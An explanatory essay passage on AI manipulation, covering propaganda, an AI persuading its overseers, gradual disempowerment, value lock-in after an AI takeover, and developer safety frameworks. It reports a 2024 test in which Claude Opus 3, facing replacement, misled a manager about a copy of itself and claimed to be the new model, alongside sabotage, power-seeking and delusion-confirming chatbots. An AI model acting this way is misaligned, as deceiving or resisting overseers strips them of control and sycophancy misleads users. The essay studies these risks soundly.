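AI manipulation could do harm even if the AI had no aims of its own, because a government or company could use it to control what people believe. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI outperformed elite debaters and professional canvassers. In *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark warns that if governments alone had this ability, authoritarian ones could use it to stay in power.

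Kulveit and colleagues point out that even autocrats need their subjects to support or at least tolerate them. A ruler who could produce that tolerance with AI would have less reason to earn it by governing decently. AI can already write propaganda about as well as professionals do. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda.

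The main reason for doubt is that distributing propaganda often costs more than writing it. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies that investigated influence operations using their systems found little evidence that people widely shared the material. Only about 1 percent of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classed as AI-generated, although this figure excludes AI text that nobody recognises. The 2026 experimenters, quoted by Clark, suggest that cheap persuasion could also help small charities, grassroots activists and people without lawyers compete with richer opponents.

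These doubts apply most strongly to open societies. A government that already runs the schools, the broadcaster and the only permitted chatbot can easily reach people and silence its critics. AI would probably strengthen such a government's control over public opinion more than it would help an outsider gain control.

### An AI that persuades its overseers

A few people may decide whether to switch an AI off, retrain it or give it more access. An AI with aims of its own could try to influence those people, and might not need to persuade the public.

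An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who follow its advice. For example, an official who relies on a system to judge whether that same system is ready for wider use gives it some influence over the decision. Some researchers have hoped to make AI safe by limiting it to answering questions, an idea that *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) places in the tradition of "boxing" AI.

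One reason an AI might want to influence such decisions is that, for most goals, the best plan keeps more options open, as Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Suppose that switching an AI off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on allows three others. If a goal assigns each of the four outcomes a value at random, the best outcome will be one of those three 75 percent of the time. An AI with a randomly chosen goal would therefore usually do better by staying on.

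Critics, including Thorstad and Tarsney, object that the result depends on which goals one assumes are likely. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If training reliably produced systems that accept being switched off, it would hardly matter what most imaginable goals would lead an AI to do. But the experiments with simulated users suggest that training can produce behaviour developers did not intend.

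Some evidence suggests that models can mislead their overseers. Bengio and colleagues reproduce part of a 2024 test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators planned to replace it. When an apparent manager asked how a copy of the model had reached another server, the model favoured a vague answer in its written reasoning. It later claimed to be the new model. The instructions had pushed it towards this behaviour, so the test shows that it could deceive an overseer but not that it would do so unprompted.

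Another experiment in the review measured sabotage. Working with an AI for half an hour raised the error rate of 108 people by 40 percentage points, even though they had money at stake. The tasks involved 40,000-word documents. People who oversee AI may also depend on it to read documents they don't have time to read themselves.

Overseers can protect themselves from manipulation by requiring everyone's agreement. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of persuading each of ten overseers, independently of the others. If any one of them can grant its request, it succeeds about 40 percent of the time. If all ten must agree, it almost never succeeds. This protection weakens if they all get their information from the same AI, because one misleading summary could persuade the whole group. Choosing overseers with AI expertise might not help much, since Bengio and colleagues report that people who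 know AI well or use it often are just as likely to be deceived as other people.

### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control without any ruler or AI planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, these institutions will have less reason to give people what they want. Changes in one could also speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

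Culture is the part of this argument closest to Mara's case. Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas for each other, a harmful ideology might no longer need healthy followers to survive. AI could also produce and test new ideas faster than societies learn to resist the dangerous ones.

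Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes acted as an emotional and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Even a model from another company could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

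The loss of influence might not feel like a loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states they live in. People might enjoy more books, music and companionship than ever while AI increasingly decides what spreads.

Sharma and colleagues offer the best data so far on how AI affects individual users. In addition to the rated conversations, they studied 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one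 of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

The false beliefs usually began as something the user already suspected, such as being under surveillance. The AI agreed enthusiastically, and the user built on its answer. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent, signs that the user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, because people do not always return to tell a chatbot what happened.

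Anthropic's models classified the conversations. When checked, more than 95 percent of their answers were within one step of human answers on a four-step scale, which is a loose standard. The study did not compare the chatbot with friends, relatives or astrologers, who may confirm people's suspicions just as readily. Problematic conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users giving ratings may also have changed.

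The study supports the larger argument about society only indirectly. A culture could drift away from what people want even if every conversation were harmless, and some people could believe falsehoods without society losing control. The two works are also not fully independent, since Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud contributed to both.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, an energy shortage or a public backlash could stop the process before people lost much influence. Societies have also banned profitable products and practices, such as leaded petrol and child labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the people who demanded those bans still had bargaining power as workers and voters. This suggests that a backlash would be more likely to succeed while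 institutions still depend on people.

### The objection that the AI has already won

Mara's AI can seize her, erase her memories, confine her for fifteen years and stop anyone from rescuing her. An AI that can do this to a whole population has already taken over, so the hypothetical describes what could follow a takeover but doesn't explain how one happens. Anyone trying to prevent a takeover would learn more by studying propaganda, growing dependence on AI, and how an AI might persuade its overseers.

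It is also unclear why such a powerful AI would try to win Mara's vote when it could cancel the referendum. Perhaps its designers made it obey the public, so it can follow its own plans only by changing what the public wants. Or perhaps it still needs people to run its power stations, and loyal workers need less guarding. Without a reason like these, the AI would be putting a lot of effort into the settlement to get something it does not need.

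A defender of the hypothetical can reply that a takeover might be temporary, but control over values could make it permanent. People under a government they hate may overthrow it one day. If the AI raises every generation to approve of its rule, perhaps nobody will want to. Values that people can no longer change are called "locked in".

Kulveit and colleagues note that harmful systems in the past still relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that these systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI that did all the necessary work itself would not face that limit. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people's loss of power becomes irreversible when they can no longer contest decisions. Mara can formally contest the AI's rule because her ballot is honest, but her upbringing makes her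 unlikely to do so.

But permanence is a demanding standard. If the AI's rule had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, its yearly risk of collapse would have to stay below about 1 in 9,500. The clonal fish and the Nicaraguan children suggest that new differences and ideas would keep appearing, any of which might start a rebellion.

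The AI would have advantages that no human regime has had. It wouldn't have to grow old or choose a successor, and it could watch each generation and learn from every near-rebellion, so its yearly risk of losing control might fall over time. Nobody has evidence of how low that risk could get. The possibility of permanent lock-in is a reason to take the hypothetical seriously, but any estimate of its likelihood is a guess.

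Lock-in could be a disaster even under an AI that governs well. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If one of those cultures had permanently fixed everyone's values, nobody could have come to value that freedom. A well-meaning AI that fixed Mara's values would likewise prevent her and her descendants from discovering its mistakes.

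### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule about manipulation. It introduced a manipulation threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably add severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and support that judgement with a written safety case.

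The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends protecting such models from theft, but does not recommend the strictest security, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning fits a propaganda campaign in an open society better than it fits Mara's settlement, where the AI has removed society's defences.

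The threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A separate level for a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation applies when the company cannot rule out that the model could seriously undermine human control. That is closer to the case of an AI deceiving its overseers. Neither level is designed to detect a slow loss of influence spread across many companies' products.

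The framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company's own release may add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful developer would set the safety standard for the rest.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's nine studies of manipulation form the basis for testing its models. The company is still exploring ethical ways to test AI's influence on deeply held personal beliefs, so its published results offer little evidence about convictions like Mara's distrust. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, praises parts of the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The framework does not specify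 who can block a release or when outside experts must take part.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks under its main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to assessing harmful manipulation and explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. That commitment does not by itself restore persuasion to the categories tracked under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

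According to the GovAI post, Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance and has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

European law puts more pressure on developers. The EU prohibits some manipulative uses of AI and also has rules for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can follow a code of practice or show compliance another way. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

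These rules will work only if developers can recognise and prevent manipulation, and Bengio and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether they can. Training a model to be truthful requires someone to decide what is true, and there is little evidence that teaching people about AI protects them from manipulation. Strict limits could also make AI less useful as a teacher or counsellor.
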